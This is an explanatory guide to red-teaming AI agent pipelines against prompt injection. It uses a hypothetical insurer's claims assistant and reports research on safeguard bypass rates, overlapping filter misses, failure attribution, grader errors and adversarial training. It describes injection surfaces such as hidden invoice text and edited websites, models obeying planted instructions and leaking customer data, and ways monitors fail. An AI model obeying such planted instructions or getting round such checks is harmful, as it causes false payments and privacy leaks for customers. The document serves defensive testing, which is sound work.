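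Li and colleagues also built a more realistic traffic pipeline from fully trained models. Ten clean images took 17.3 seconds and produced six jobs for the license plate reader. The attacked versions took 30 minutes and produced 9,315. Throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second, a 96-fold loss. (The unrounded times give a factor of 104.) The researchers then tried several common ways of managing the load:

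| Condition | Images per second | License plate jobs completed | Jobs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defense | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, ignoring less confident detections | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, same filter plus batches of 16 | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batches of 16 plus limited queues | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |

Limited queues restored most of the speed by discarding any job that arrived when a queue was full. The pipeline dropped 96.7% of its license plate jobs this way, while the same queues dropped no jobs with clean images. Li and colleagues call the dropped jobs silent data loss, because an operator who monitored only throughput would think the system had largely recovered.

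However, the 96.7% is a share of jobs, not of real cars. The attack had altered every image, and nearly all the discarded jobs came from objects that did not exist. Li and colleagues argue that jobs from real cars would be discarded at the same rate if attacked and ordinary images shared a queue, but they did not test limited queues with such a mix.

They did test other defenses on it. Without any defense, altering one image in 100 cut throughput from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second, and altering ten cut it to 0.037. Batching and the confidence filter together raised throughput to 0.69 when one image in 100 was altered, but only to 0.11 when ten were. A separate classifier trained to recognize altered images gave inconsistent results. In five runs with one altered image among 100, it caught the image three times, leaving throughput at about 0.67, and missed it twice, leaving throughput at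 0.30, so the average of 0.52 is not typical of any run.

The realism of the study is limited in several ways:

- The five main pipelines used untrained or partly trained models, so they provide evidence about computing load but not about accuracy.
- The computation figures for the home appliance pipeline apparently leave out its final language model. The total for a clean image is 3.25 billion operations, but a model with 72 billion parameters needs roughly 144 billion to process one token. The reported 870-fold increase therefore overstates the growth in the whole computing bill, and the response time only doubled.
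- Nobody has deployed the more realistic traffic pipeline. Even without an attack, it handled only about one image every two seconds, which is slow for a traffic camera.
- The attack altered digital images. A traffic camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker would need access to the video feed or a way to produce the same effect on the road.

The attack was also weaker when the researchers knew the pipeline's layout but had to develop the alterations on a different detector. In that case it multiplied computation by 3.6 to 58, which still matters to a business that pays for computing by the job.

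An attacker can reach an insurer's system more easily than a traffic camera's, because claimants upload files themselves. If a one-page invoice caused the document reader to list 900 separate repairs, and each repair triggered a price check, the assistant could decide that claim correctly but still delay everyone else's.

### When one filter misses what another missed

A filter can also act as a router. For example, Anthropic's safety classifiers can send a request from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found Opus 5 with this fallback slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, but judged the combination safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. Opus 4.8 is also much easier than Opus 5 to hijack through planted instructions when neither model has extra safeguards. Anthropic does not report whether an attacker could deliberately trigger a classifier to reach Opus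 4.8.

More often, a filter simply blocks what it detects, and developers add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. The benefit depends on how much their misses overlap:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those also missed by the second

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. But if the second filter misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 10% × 60% = 6%. Here is how 1,000 attacks would divide in each case:

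| Result | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters miss the attack | 10 | 60 |
| Only the first misses it | 90 | 40 |
| Only the second misses it | 90 | 40 |
| Both catch it | 810 | 860 |

Each filter misses 100 attacks in both columns, so testing the filters separately would not distinguish the two cases. But six times as many attacks get past both filters in the second case. A tester who knows only that each filter misses 10% of attacks can conclude only that together they miss between 0% and 10%.

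Filters are likely to overlap in what they miss when they learn from similar examples or look for the same signs. For example, Singh and Pawar's three checks for false numbers missed mostly the same errors.

Testers therefore have to measure the second filter's *conditional miss rate*, the share it misses among attacks that got past the first. They can do this by running both filters on every attack, including those the first one blocks, and recording both verdicts. This takes many attacks, because if the first filter misses 10% of 1,000, only 100 remain for estimating how often the second one fails. An adaptive attacker would revise those 100 to get past the second filter, so a rate measured with static attacks may be too low.

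The insurer's guard model should be tested in the same way, by measuring how often it blocks the bad decisions that the orchestrator actually makes after reading a tampered file. A high score on a general collection of harmful decisions would not show this rate.

### Results with safeguards on and off

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its models with and without some of its safeguards. *Probes* inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page, before the model acts on it. *Auto mode*, Anthropic's strongest protection for browsing, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios where at least one succeeded. All models had thinking turned on, and attackers had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser and 200 in the other tests.

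| Model and setting | Safeguard | Success with it off | Success with it on | On ÷ off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | Auto mode | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, browser | Auto mode | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Probes | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 30% |
| Opus 5, coding | Probes | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 32% |
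| Mythos 5, coding | Probes | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 91% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | Probes | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 72% |
| Opus 5, computer use | Probes | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 46% |

The last column estimates the safeguard's conditional miss rate, which is the share of attacks that got past the safeguard among those that would have beaten the model. The estimate is rough because the two rates may come from different attempts, and some are based on very few successes. For Opus 5 in computer use, only about 7 of 2,800 attempts succeeded with probes on.

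Even so, the probes' effectiveness clearly varied by type of task. With Opus 4.8, they let through about 30% of otherwise successful attacks in coding and 72% in computer use. A developer who tested the probes only on coding tasks would have greatly overestimated their effectiveness in computer use.

In the browser, auto mode stopped almost every attack. With it, Opus 4.8 went from failing on nearly a third of attempts to failing once in 1,290, and Opus 5 did not fail at all. For browser users with auto mode, the large difference between the two models without safeguards therefore mattered very little in this test. Opus 5's true failure rate may still be above zero, since a rare failure could easily not occur in 1,290 attempts.

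Anthropic writes that auto mode's two layers fail independently, because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. This is a good reason to expect their failures to overlap less than those of two filters that read the same text, but it is not evidence that they fail independently. Showing that would require the classifier's miss rate on attacks that had passed the probes, which Anthropic does not give. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the professional attackers could revise their attacks after auto mode blocked them.

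In earlier browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and compared two generations of safeguards. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. Across the four models tested, the old safeguards let through 78% to 95% of otherwise successful attacks, and the improved ones 14% to 20%. The old safeguards added little protection against attacks that could beat the model, though they may have worked well on easier ones.

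Filters can also help less when an attacker makes repeated attempts. With probes on, fewer attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in computer use, but the attacker still broke eight scenarios, compared with seven without them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports a somewhat better result for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

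### False alarms and lost tasks

A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so this rate means little without a measure of how much useful work still gets done. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate or count of completed tasks alongside its results for probes and auto mode.

Sun and colleagues did measure false alarms for three simple filters that look for strange text and cut words from the end of a suspicious query. Each filter had five settings, and the table shows the loosest and the strictest:

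| What the filter looks for | Attacks stopped, loosest to strictest | False alarms, loosest to strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable wording | 14.5% to 62.5% | 6.6% to 24.8% |
| Unusual characters | 3.5% to 25.5% | 2.0% to 6.5% |
| Few characters per token | 32.0% to 79.0% | 14.7% to 45.5% |

The filter that stopped the most attacks also flagged almost half of the ordinary queries as attacks. In the PIPETTE study (described in the next section), one filter reduced the share of user tasks completed to only 16%.

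When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block more honest inputs than attacks. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 claims contain planted instructions, and the insurer's guard model catches 90% of them but wrongly blocks 2% of honest claims. It will block 18 attacks and about 200 honest claims, so only one blocked claim in 12 is an attack. If nobody reviews the blocked claims, about 200 honest customers go unpaid. If a claims handler spends ten minutes on each one, the reviews will take about 36 hours. That may be worthwhile if each attack would have cost $5,000, but the insurer needs to know both the review time and the loss per attack to judge.

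Adding a second guard can block more honest claims. If it also blocks 2% of them and either guard can stop a payment, the total will range from about 200, if both guards block the same claims, to about 400, if they block different ones. Two similar guards tend to raise fewer false alarms than two very different ones, but they also tend to miss more of the same attacks. To choose between these pairings, the insurer needs to run honest and tampered claims through the complete system and count wrongful payments, wrongly blocked claims and hours of review.

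## How to stress-test a whole pipeline

Testers need to be able to trace each wrong payment to its cause, and to tell whether a low number of wrong payments reflects a secure pipeline or a weak attack. The following procedure provides for both:

1. Map the components and every point where outsiders can place content.
2. Write the threat model.
3. Decide which failures count.
4. Run each task clean.
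5. Run the same task under attack.
6. Record every intermediate output in both runs.
7. Locate the first fault in each failed run.
8. Repair it and retest with fresh attacks.

The first three steps have to come before any results, because a team that defines failure after seeing the results may unintentionally choose a definition that its system passes.

### Entry points and attackers

A careful map of the insurer's assistant may show entry points beyond the obvious one, the documents that claimants, garages and clinics send. The reader may also take in file names, text inside photographs, and emails from the claimant. If the orchestrator looks up earlier claims, a garage can reach it through a note in last year's file. If the assistant checks repair prices online, anyone who edits a garage's website can also reach the orchestrator.

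*GreyZone* (2026) separates three parts of an attack: the *objective* (the violation the attacker wants), the *surface* (the interface or content the attacker can reach) and the *payload* (the input itself). The insurer can draw up a grid of objectives and surfaces. Suppose it lists four objectives: a false payment, a payment to the wrong account, a leak of another customer's data, and a stalled queue. With the six surfaces above, that makes 24 combinations. A team that has only tested whether text hidden in invoices can produce false payments has covered one of them.

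The threat model then covers who can write to each surface, how often, and what they know. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A new random code for each claim could qualify. The guard model's instructions are a poor secret, because former employees may remember them and claimants can infer parts of them from what the guard blocks.

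A test described as "adaptive" can still leave a gap in the threat model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who know the defense and design around it from attackers who revise their attack after each response, and a test may include one without the other. For example, Nasr and colleagues first attacked the MELON defense by revising their attempts without using any knowledge of how it worked.

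### Which failures count

A wrongful payment is only one way a pipeline can fail, and different failures need different repairs. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) sorted the outcomes of a three-stage pipeline into categories. One stage made a decision, one audited it, and one handled escalated problems, all using the model GLM-5.2. The 60 cases came from complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, and each ran with four versions of the evidence: clean, compressed so that details were lost, partly missing, and mixed with conflicting material. The study included no attacks, but its categories are also useful for classifying the results of attacks.

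| Outcome | Meaning | Sequences (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Parser failure | A stage's output did not have the required format | 143 |
| Detected but not recovered | The audit noticed bad evidence, but the last stage did not fix the problem | 71 |
| False assurance | The audit gave unwarranted reassurance | 3 |
| Incomplete execution | A stage left no usable record, because of a timeout or connection error | 6 |
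| Success | None of the above | 17 |

The scheme has no category for an *undetected error*, in which every output is well formed, no stage detects a problem, and the decision is wrong. Such a sequence could count as a success, because Rahman took the scores from fields that the model had filled in. There may have been no undetected errors in this experiment, since all 141 readable audits of damaged evidence identified the damage. But an insurer still has to count them, because they are what a dishonest claimant wants.

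An undetected error also differs from false assurance. If the guard model checks only for abusive language, a false repair price gets through as an undetected error, and the pipeline needs a new check. If the guard checks the price and wrongly approves it, that is false assurance, and the existing check needs to be improved.

Rahman's results also show why testers need the clean run. Of the 60 sequences with clean evidence, 43 failed, 40 because of the output format. All 180 sequences with damaged evidence failed, but a tester without the clean results would have blamed the damage for problems that were already there. Format errors became less common when the evidence was worse. At the decision stage, well-formed outputs rose from 51% with clean evidence to 85% with compressed evidence, so an operator who monitored only the format would have seen an improvement. Rahman ran the experiment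 only once. Some of the failures may also have been sensible refusals, because Rahman did not measure whether a stage had safely declined to decide.

Crashes can also make a pipeline look secure. Suppose that 40 of 100 attacked claims end in a format error before they reach the guard, the pipeline's last defense, and that the insurer wrongly pays 15 of the other 60. The attack success rate is 15% of all claims but 25% of those the pipeline finished. The 85 unpaid claims can't all count as attacks the pipeline resisted, because 40 of them never reached the guard. If the attack caused the crashes, the attacker may have achieved another objective on the insurer's list, a stalled queue.

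### Running each claim twice

The testers first run an untouched claim, with a payment tool that logs transfers instead of making them. They then add the attack to the same claim and change nothing else. A third version replaces the attack with harmless text of the same length, which helps separate the effect of the attack from that of a longer document. Because the models' answers vary, the testers run each version several times and compare the results statistically.

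*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of failures in multi-agent systems, lists the minimum to record for each step: the input, the output, which agent acted, and identifiers for the step and the agent. The insurer should also record each tool call, as well as each model's version because a developer may update a hosted model without notice.

These records make it possible to examine each component while the complete system runs, as Chowdhury and D'Souza recommend. They warn against testing components only in isolation, and argue that testing the whole system from outside also falls short because it reveals failures but not their causes.

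| What the testers examine | What they can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reader alone | Whether it omits a suspicious date | Whether the orchestrator would have caught the problem anyway |
| Each part inside the running pipeline | Where a false price entered and which parts passed it on | Errors that are the same in the clean and attacked runs |
| The final payment only | Whether the insurer lost money | The cause, and attacks that only the last check stopped |

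It is easiest to start by checking the final payments, which matter most to the insurer, but they don't show where attacks were stopped. Suppose testers submit 200 tampered claims. The reader passes on the false content in 90, the orchestrator approves 50 of those, and the guard stops 20, leaving 30 false payments. Someone who saw only the payments would know that 15% of the attacks worked, but not that a way around the guard would raise this to 25%.

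### SETA and its rail-inspection trial

SETA, the framework Chowdhury and D'Souza published in January 2026, automates this kind of comparison using *metamorphic relations*, which are rules for how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Testers can check these rules without knowing the right answer. For example, the repair cost in the reader's summary should stay the same if somebody adds a blank page or hidden instructions to the invoice.

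SETA runs the system on an original input and an altered one. For each run it stores an *execution trace*, a tree that records which components ran and each one's inputs and outputs. It then matches the two trees and checks every component's relations. A component passes only if all its relations hold, and the system passes only if every component does.

The *failure-contribution score* of a component is the share of failed runs in which that component broke a relation. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives attribution weights that add up to 1. The insurer's 200 tampered claims would give these results:

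| Part | Claims in which false content reached it | Claims in which it failed | Failure contribution | Attribution weight | Failure rate when exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 200 | 90 | 100% | 53% | 45% |
| Orchestrator | 90 | 50 | 56% | 29% | 56% |
| Guard model | 50 | 30 | 33% | 18% | 60% |

The guard failed more often than any other part when false content reached it. Its attribution weight is still the lowest because the earlier parts gave it fewer chances to fail, so the weights alone suggest that it is the insurer's smallest problem. Testers should therefore report the last column alongside the score.

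Chowdhury and D'Souza tried SETA on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects in pictures taken from the front of a train and passes some of them to five specialist classifiers, such as one that reads speed signs. They altered the pictures with simulated weather, blur and camera noise. The detector had to find no new objects, and the remaining objects had to keep their labels and have boxes that overlapped the originals by more than 90%. No additional classifiers could run, and each classifier had to give the same label as before.

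Here are their attribution scores for five of the ten kinds of alteration they report:

| Alteration | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.10 |

The detector had the highest score for all ten alterations, so engineers would probably start there. But it also processes every picture, while a classifier runs only when the detector finds the right kind of object. The attribution weights also don't add up to 1, as they should, so it is safer to treat them as a rough ranking than as shares of the blame. The other three classifiers never ran, so their default scores of zero don't measure their robustness.

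The relations can miss a dangerous failure. If fog completely hides a stop signal, the detector finds no new objects, so all four of its relations hold. SETA can count cases where a classifier ran on the original picture but not on the altered one, but it adds them to the classifier's score even though the detector caused them. A missed signal could be the most serious error such a system makes, so a safety test should also require that important objects still be detected.

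In a simpler check on three image classifiers, SETA estimated each model's accuracy to within two percentage points. It ranked a custom-built network last, with an estimated accuracy of 81.3%, although VGG16's measured accuracy was slightly lower (79.8% against the custom network's 80.0%). Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores measure correlation, not cause. They also did not search for the worst alterations, so the rail results cannot be used to predict how the system would perform against an attacker.

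### Locating the first fault

To find what caused a failure, testers can correct one step and run the rest again. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step a *decisive error* if correcting it would have made the run succeed. When several steps qualify, the convention is to choose the earliest. *CoLFA* (2026) adds that wrong content at a step does not prove that the decisive error happened there, because the agent may have repeated what it received.

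Applied carelessly, this definition would blame the reader for every attack that arrives in a document. For example, the forged notice raises a repair estimate from $3,000 to $4,800 but has too early a date. The reader reports only the new price, and the insurer pays. If the testers substitute the summary from the clean run, they also remove the attack, so the orchestrator will almost certainly decide correctly and the reader will get the blame.

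A fairer correction is the summary a careful reader would have written from the *tampered* file, with both prices and both dates. If the orchestrator now flags the notice, the reader's omission caused the failure. If it still approves $4,800, the orchestrator needs fixing too. Testers should repeat each rerun a few times, since a single success could be luck.

Doing this by hand for hundreds of failures is slow, but a model can help choose which steps to examine. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that irrelevant detail in a long record can hide the original error among its consequences. It proposes selecting the suspicious steps first and showing the model only those, with their immediate context.

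The best place for a repair may be later in the pipeline than the earliest fault. For example, comparing account numbers in the payment tool may stop a redirected payment more reliably than retraining the reader, even if the reader made the first mistake.

### Errors by automated graders

Testers can tell from a log whether the payment tool sent money to the wrong account. Other failures require judgment to detect, such as a letter to a claimant that reveals another customer's medical history. Testers often use a language model to make these judgments, which adds its errors to the results.

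*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with graders besides the risk that an attack fools them. Many graders count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defense that resembles the grader can also get a nearly perfect score, because both miss the same attacks. The insurer should therefore not use its guard model, or a closely related model, to decide whether the guard model failed.

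A grader that passed an earlier check may be unreliable in a new test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with human labels and found that good results on ordinary harmful text did not always carry over to new attacks or different target models. Some attacks distort the target's answers, and models differ in how they write. Individual graders' scores were also not consistently related to human ratings.

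The best safeguard is to have people check both the successes and the failures that the grader reports. Suppose a grader labels 100 of 1,000 attacks successful. People review 50 of the 100 and agree with 40, which suggests about 80 real successes. They also review 100 of the 900 supposed failures and find that three had succeeded, which suggests another 27. The estimated total is 107, close to the grader's count, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With so few errors in the second sample, the number of missed successes could plausibly be from about 6 to 77. Reviewing only the reported successes would have given an estimate of 80 and no hint of this uncertainty.

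The reviewers should not know the grader's verdict, and the sample should cover every type of attack and every model. If two reviewers often disagree, the definition of failure probably needs more work.

### Was the attack strong enough?

A low success rate can mean that the testers made a mistake. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a list of checks for attacks on image classifiers, and several carry over to pipelines:

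- *Remove the defense.* The attack should work much better with the guard model switched off. If it still fails, something other than the guard may be stopping it, such as an error in the test software.
- *Attack something known to be weak.* A new attack method should succeed against a pipeline that the testers have deliberately made easy to fool.
- *Give the attacker more power.* A tester who may write the reader's summary directly should do better than one who can only edit an invoice. With no limits at all, the attack should always succeed.
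- *Double the effort.* If going from 100 to 200 attempts raises the success rate from 12% to 19%, the search had not finished at 100.
- *Compare with random changes.* If random edits succeed where the designed attack fails, the designed attack needs improvement.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting the inputs on which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose one attack succeeds on 20 of 200 claims and another succeeds on 20 different ones. Each has a 10% success rate, but the pipeline is vulnerable on 20% of the claims. A third attack much like the first would take time to run and expose few new failures. They warn against following their list mechanically, since a useless defense could pass every check and some of the strongest defenses of the time failed at least one.

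Human testers can find attacks that a program would not try. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defense that turns text into images, seven experts spent 144 hours and submitted 2,894 injection strategies. Of these, 386 worked against at least one model. The work cost about $20,000, or roughly $52 per successful strategy. The researchers counted a task as broken if either a human or an automated attack succeeded.

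Rando and colleagues argue that attack strength is harder to judge for language models than for image classifiers. Attacks on image classifiers had fixed limits and a clear goal, but someone attacking a language model can write almost anything, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Automatic search is also less reliable on text, so testers can't be confident that they have found attacks close to the worst case. And when a developer silently updates a model, nobody can repeat the earlier test.

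Some of this applies less to the insurer. Rando and colleagues note that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, and a false payment is easier to define than a harmful answer. But the range of possible documents is practically unlimited, and a realistic test needs working tools, files and accounts.

They also claim, based on work from 2024, that people find stronger attacks than programs do. Nasr and colleagues found the same in 2025, but *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that an attacker model trained through self-play substantially outperformed human testers on a set of prompt-injection tasks. The researchers add that this does not mean the model is better than people in general. A team that can afford human testers and an attacker model should use both.

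Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument, including that slower progress is to be expected now that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, and that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They accept that average resistance may have improved but doubt that the worst case has improved much. They propose studying narrower problems that researchers can define exactly, alongside demonstrations of real vulnerabilities. The insurer could likewise run one test with fixed limits, such as 100 added words in one invoice, to track progress from month to month, and a second test without those limits to look for new weaknesses.

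### Repairing and retesting with fresh attacks

Once testers have found successful attacks, developers often train the model to resist them. He et al. found in November 2026 that training on more successful attacks does not necessarily produce a better defense.

The researchers ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection and tested them with three attack methods not used in the training. They repeated this with a second model and a second training method, and with PIPETTE, their own attacker.

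The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three methods broke. "Imitation" means training on recorded examples of correct behavior, and "reinforcement" means rewarding the model for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 | 19 | 8 |
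| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith collected more attacks for both models but produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons. Only the first of these differences is large, and the other two are one or two tasks each. A larger collection doesn't necessarily weaken the defense, since PIPETTE collected the most attacks (8,299 against Qwen3-4B) and produced the best defenses.

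The likely explanation is that many of the attacks were rewordings. An automated attacker that finds a working technique keeps earning rewards for reusing it. RL-Hammer included a reward for variety, but its attacker could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE instead uses language models to describe *how* each successful attack redirects the agent, groups similar descriptions, and gives an extra reward for a technique that the existing groups don't cover. *AutoPI* (2026) also aims for substantially different attacks instead of copies of one.

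He and colleagues measured variety by how well the techniques in each collection explained attacks from an unseen set. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection leveled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. They had not checked the model that assigned these scores against human judgment, and they don't claim that lack of variety was the only cause.

The researchers tested only 40 of the 420 available tasks, because attacking all of them with both adaptive methods could have taken 209,160 runs for each defense. They chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the undefended Qwen3-4B, ten from each of four areas (banking, Slack, travel and office work). The results are therefore a stress test on known weak spots, not an estimate for all 420 tasks. The 40 tasks also share only 17 attacker goals, and all ten Slack tasks have the same one, so the set provides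 less independent evidence than 40 tasks with different goals would.

The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the material it just read contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. The next table shows results on the same 40 tasks against the stronger of two adaptive attackers, which had up to 248 attempts per task. SecOPD is an earlier training-based defense.

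| Model and defense | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, none | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 10.0% | 82.5% |

A pipeline can complete the user's task and still carry out an attack. The undefended Qwen3.6-27B completed 39 of the 40 user tasks and followed the attacker's instructions in 28, so it did both in at least 27. The insurer's assistant could likewise settle a claim correctly and leak a customer's address in the same run. Testers should therefore count the runs in which the user's task succeeds *and* the attack fails.

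Testers also need to measure how many tasks the agent completes under attack, not just on clean data. With PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, Qwen3-4B completed 63.9% of clean tasks, slightly more than without it (61.9%). But under one static attack on the full 420 tasks, it completed only 16.2% with PromptGuard, compared with 31.9% with no defense and 58.1% with PIPETTE. PromptGuard let through 0.2% of these attacks and PIPETTE 1.4%, so a buyer who looked only at clean tasks and attack success would have preferred PromptGuard. Training can also reduce task completion. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama-8B's completion rate on clean tasks from 40.2% to 15.5%.

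PIPETTE's results could still be too favorable. The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defense, but the two adaptive attackers used their standard instructions, which weren't tailored to PIPETTE, and learned only from the agent's responses. They also ran on a model with just 4 billion parameters. The researchers collected training attacks only against the original model, so they could have missed weaknesses that the training introduced.

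Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor tested, since a count of successful attacks mostly measures the testers' effort. The variety of techniques also matters when the insurer repairs its reader by training it on those attacks. Suppose the testers have 500 successful attacks, of which 460 use one technique and 40 are split among four others. If they train the reader on 450 and keep a random 50 for the retest, about 46 of those 50 will use the same technique as most of the training examples. It would be better to keep at least one whole technique out of the training, and to have people who haven't seen the training examples attack the repaired pipeline.

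## Measuring the gap between clean and attacked runs

The insurer's testers have run 500 claims through the assistant twice, once untouched and once with planted instructions. Summarizing the results takes more than one number, because an attack can stop useful work, cause harm, or do both.

### Three measures

Testers need three figures: the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks that reach their goal. The four hypothetical pipelines below show why. Each row differs from the one above it in only one figure.

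| Pipeline | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, attacked | Attacks that reach their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every claim | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops whenever it finds hidden text | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores hidden text | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Settles the claim but often leaks data | 90% | 90% | 60% |

Nobody can hijack the pipeline that refuses every claim, but it is useless. If ranked by attack success alone, it would tie with the pipeline that ignores hidden text and completes the work. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, warn that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" and recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores. The pipeline that stops at hidden text works well when nobody attacks it, but anyone who can write in a file can block the claim by adding hidden text. The last pipeline completes as many tasks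 as the one above it, but in 60% of attacks it also sends the attacker another customer's address.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a benchmark for web agents that separately counts attacks that divert the agent and attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If the orchestrator approves a false claim and the guard model then blocks it, the attack has diverted part of the pipeline, but the attacker does not get the money.

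### A paired comparison

Here are the insurer's results for the 500 claims. A claim counts as right if the assistant settled it correctly.

| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Wrong when clean | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 365 | 135 | 500 |

The assistant got 90% of claims right without an attack and 73% with one, a gap of 17 percentage points. Under attack, it got 135 of 500 claims wrong, a failure rate of 27%. It made false payments on 100 of these, and in the other 35 it underpaid, refused a valid claim or never finished. The attack success rate counts only the false payments, so it is 20%, which differs from both the gap and the failure rate.

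The attack success rate can exceed the gap because the gap leaves out claims that went wrong in both runs. Only 90 claims went from right to wrong, so at least 10 of the 100 false payments were on claims the assistant also got wrong in the clean run. The testers should check whether it made the same false payments in that run. If it did, the planted instructions may not have caused them.

The 17-point gap would vary somewhat with a different sample of claims. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Let *b* be the number of claims right only when clean (90), *c* the number right only under attack (5), and *n* the total (500). Then:

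gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The standard error is 1.8 points, and the interval extends about twice that far (3.5 points) in each direction, from 13.5 to 20.5.

If the testers treated the paired runs as two separate samples of 500 claims, the margin would widen to 4.7 points. Some claims are hard with or without an attack, and one of two separate samples might happen to contain more of them. Running the same claims twice removes that source of chance. Separate samples would need about 890 claims each to bring the margin back to 3.5 points.

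Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the models' answers. That randomness probably explains some of the five claims that went right only under attack, and a few of the 90 as well. Running the clean version a second time would show how many claims get a different result without any attack.

Both runs should also get the same number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier comparison of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model. The best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of prompts within about 50 attempts, while 31% of the unmodified prompts succeeded in one attempt. When the researchers gave each unmodified prompt 50 attempts, using a setting that makes answers more random, 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the remaining five points mean little, but most of the original 57-point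 difference could have come from the extra attempts.

Some of those prompts weren't harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a prompt properly fails the test with or without a jailbreak, so these prompts make the gap look smaller than it is.

### When no attack succeeds

With no successes at all, the usual formula for a margin of error gives zero, as though the testers were certain that the system never fails. A better approach is to look for the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced no failures. If each of *n* independent trials succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% bound:

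upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent draws from a wider population, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%, or one scenario in 43. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials without a successful attack.

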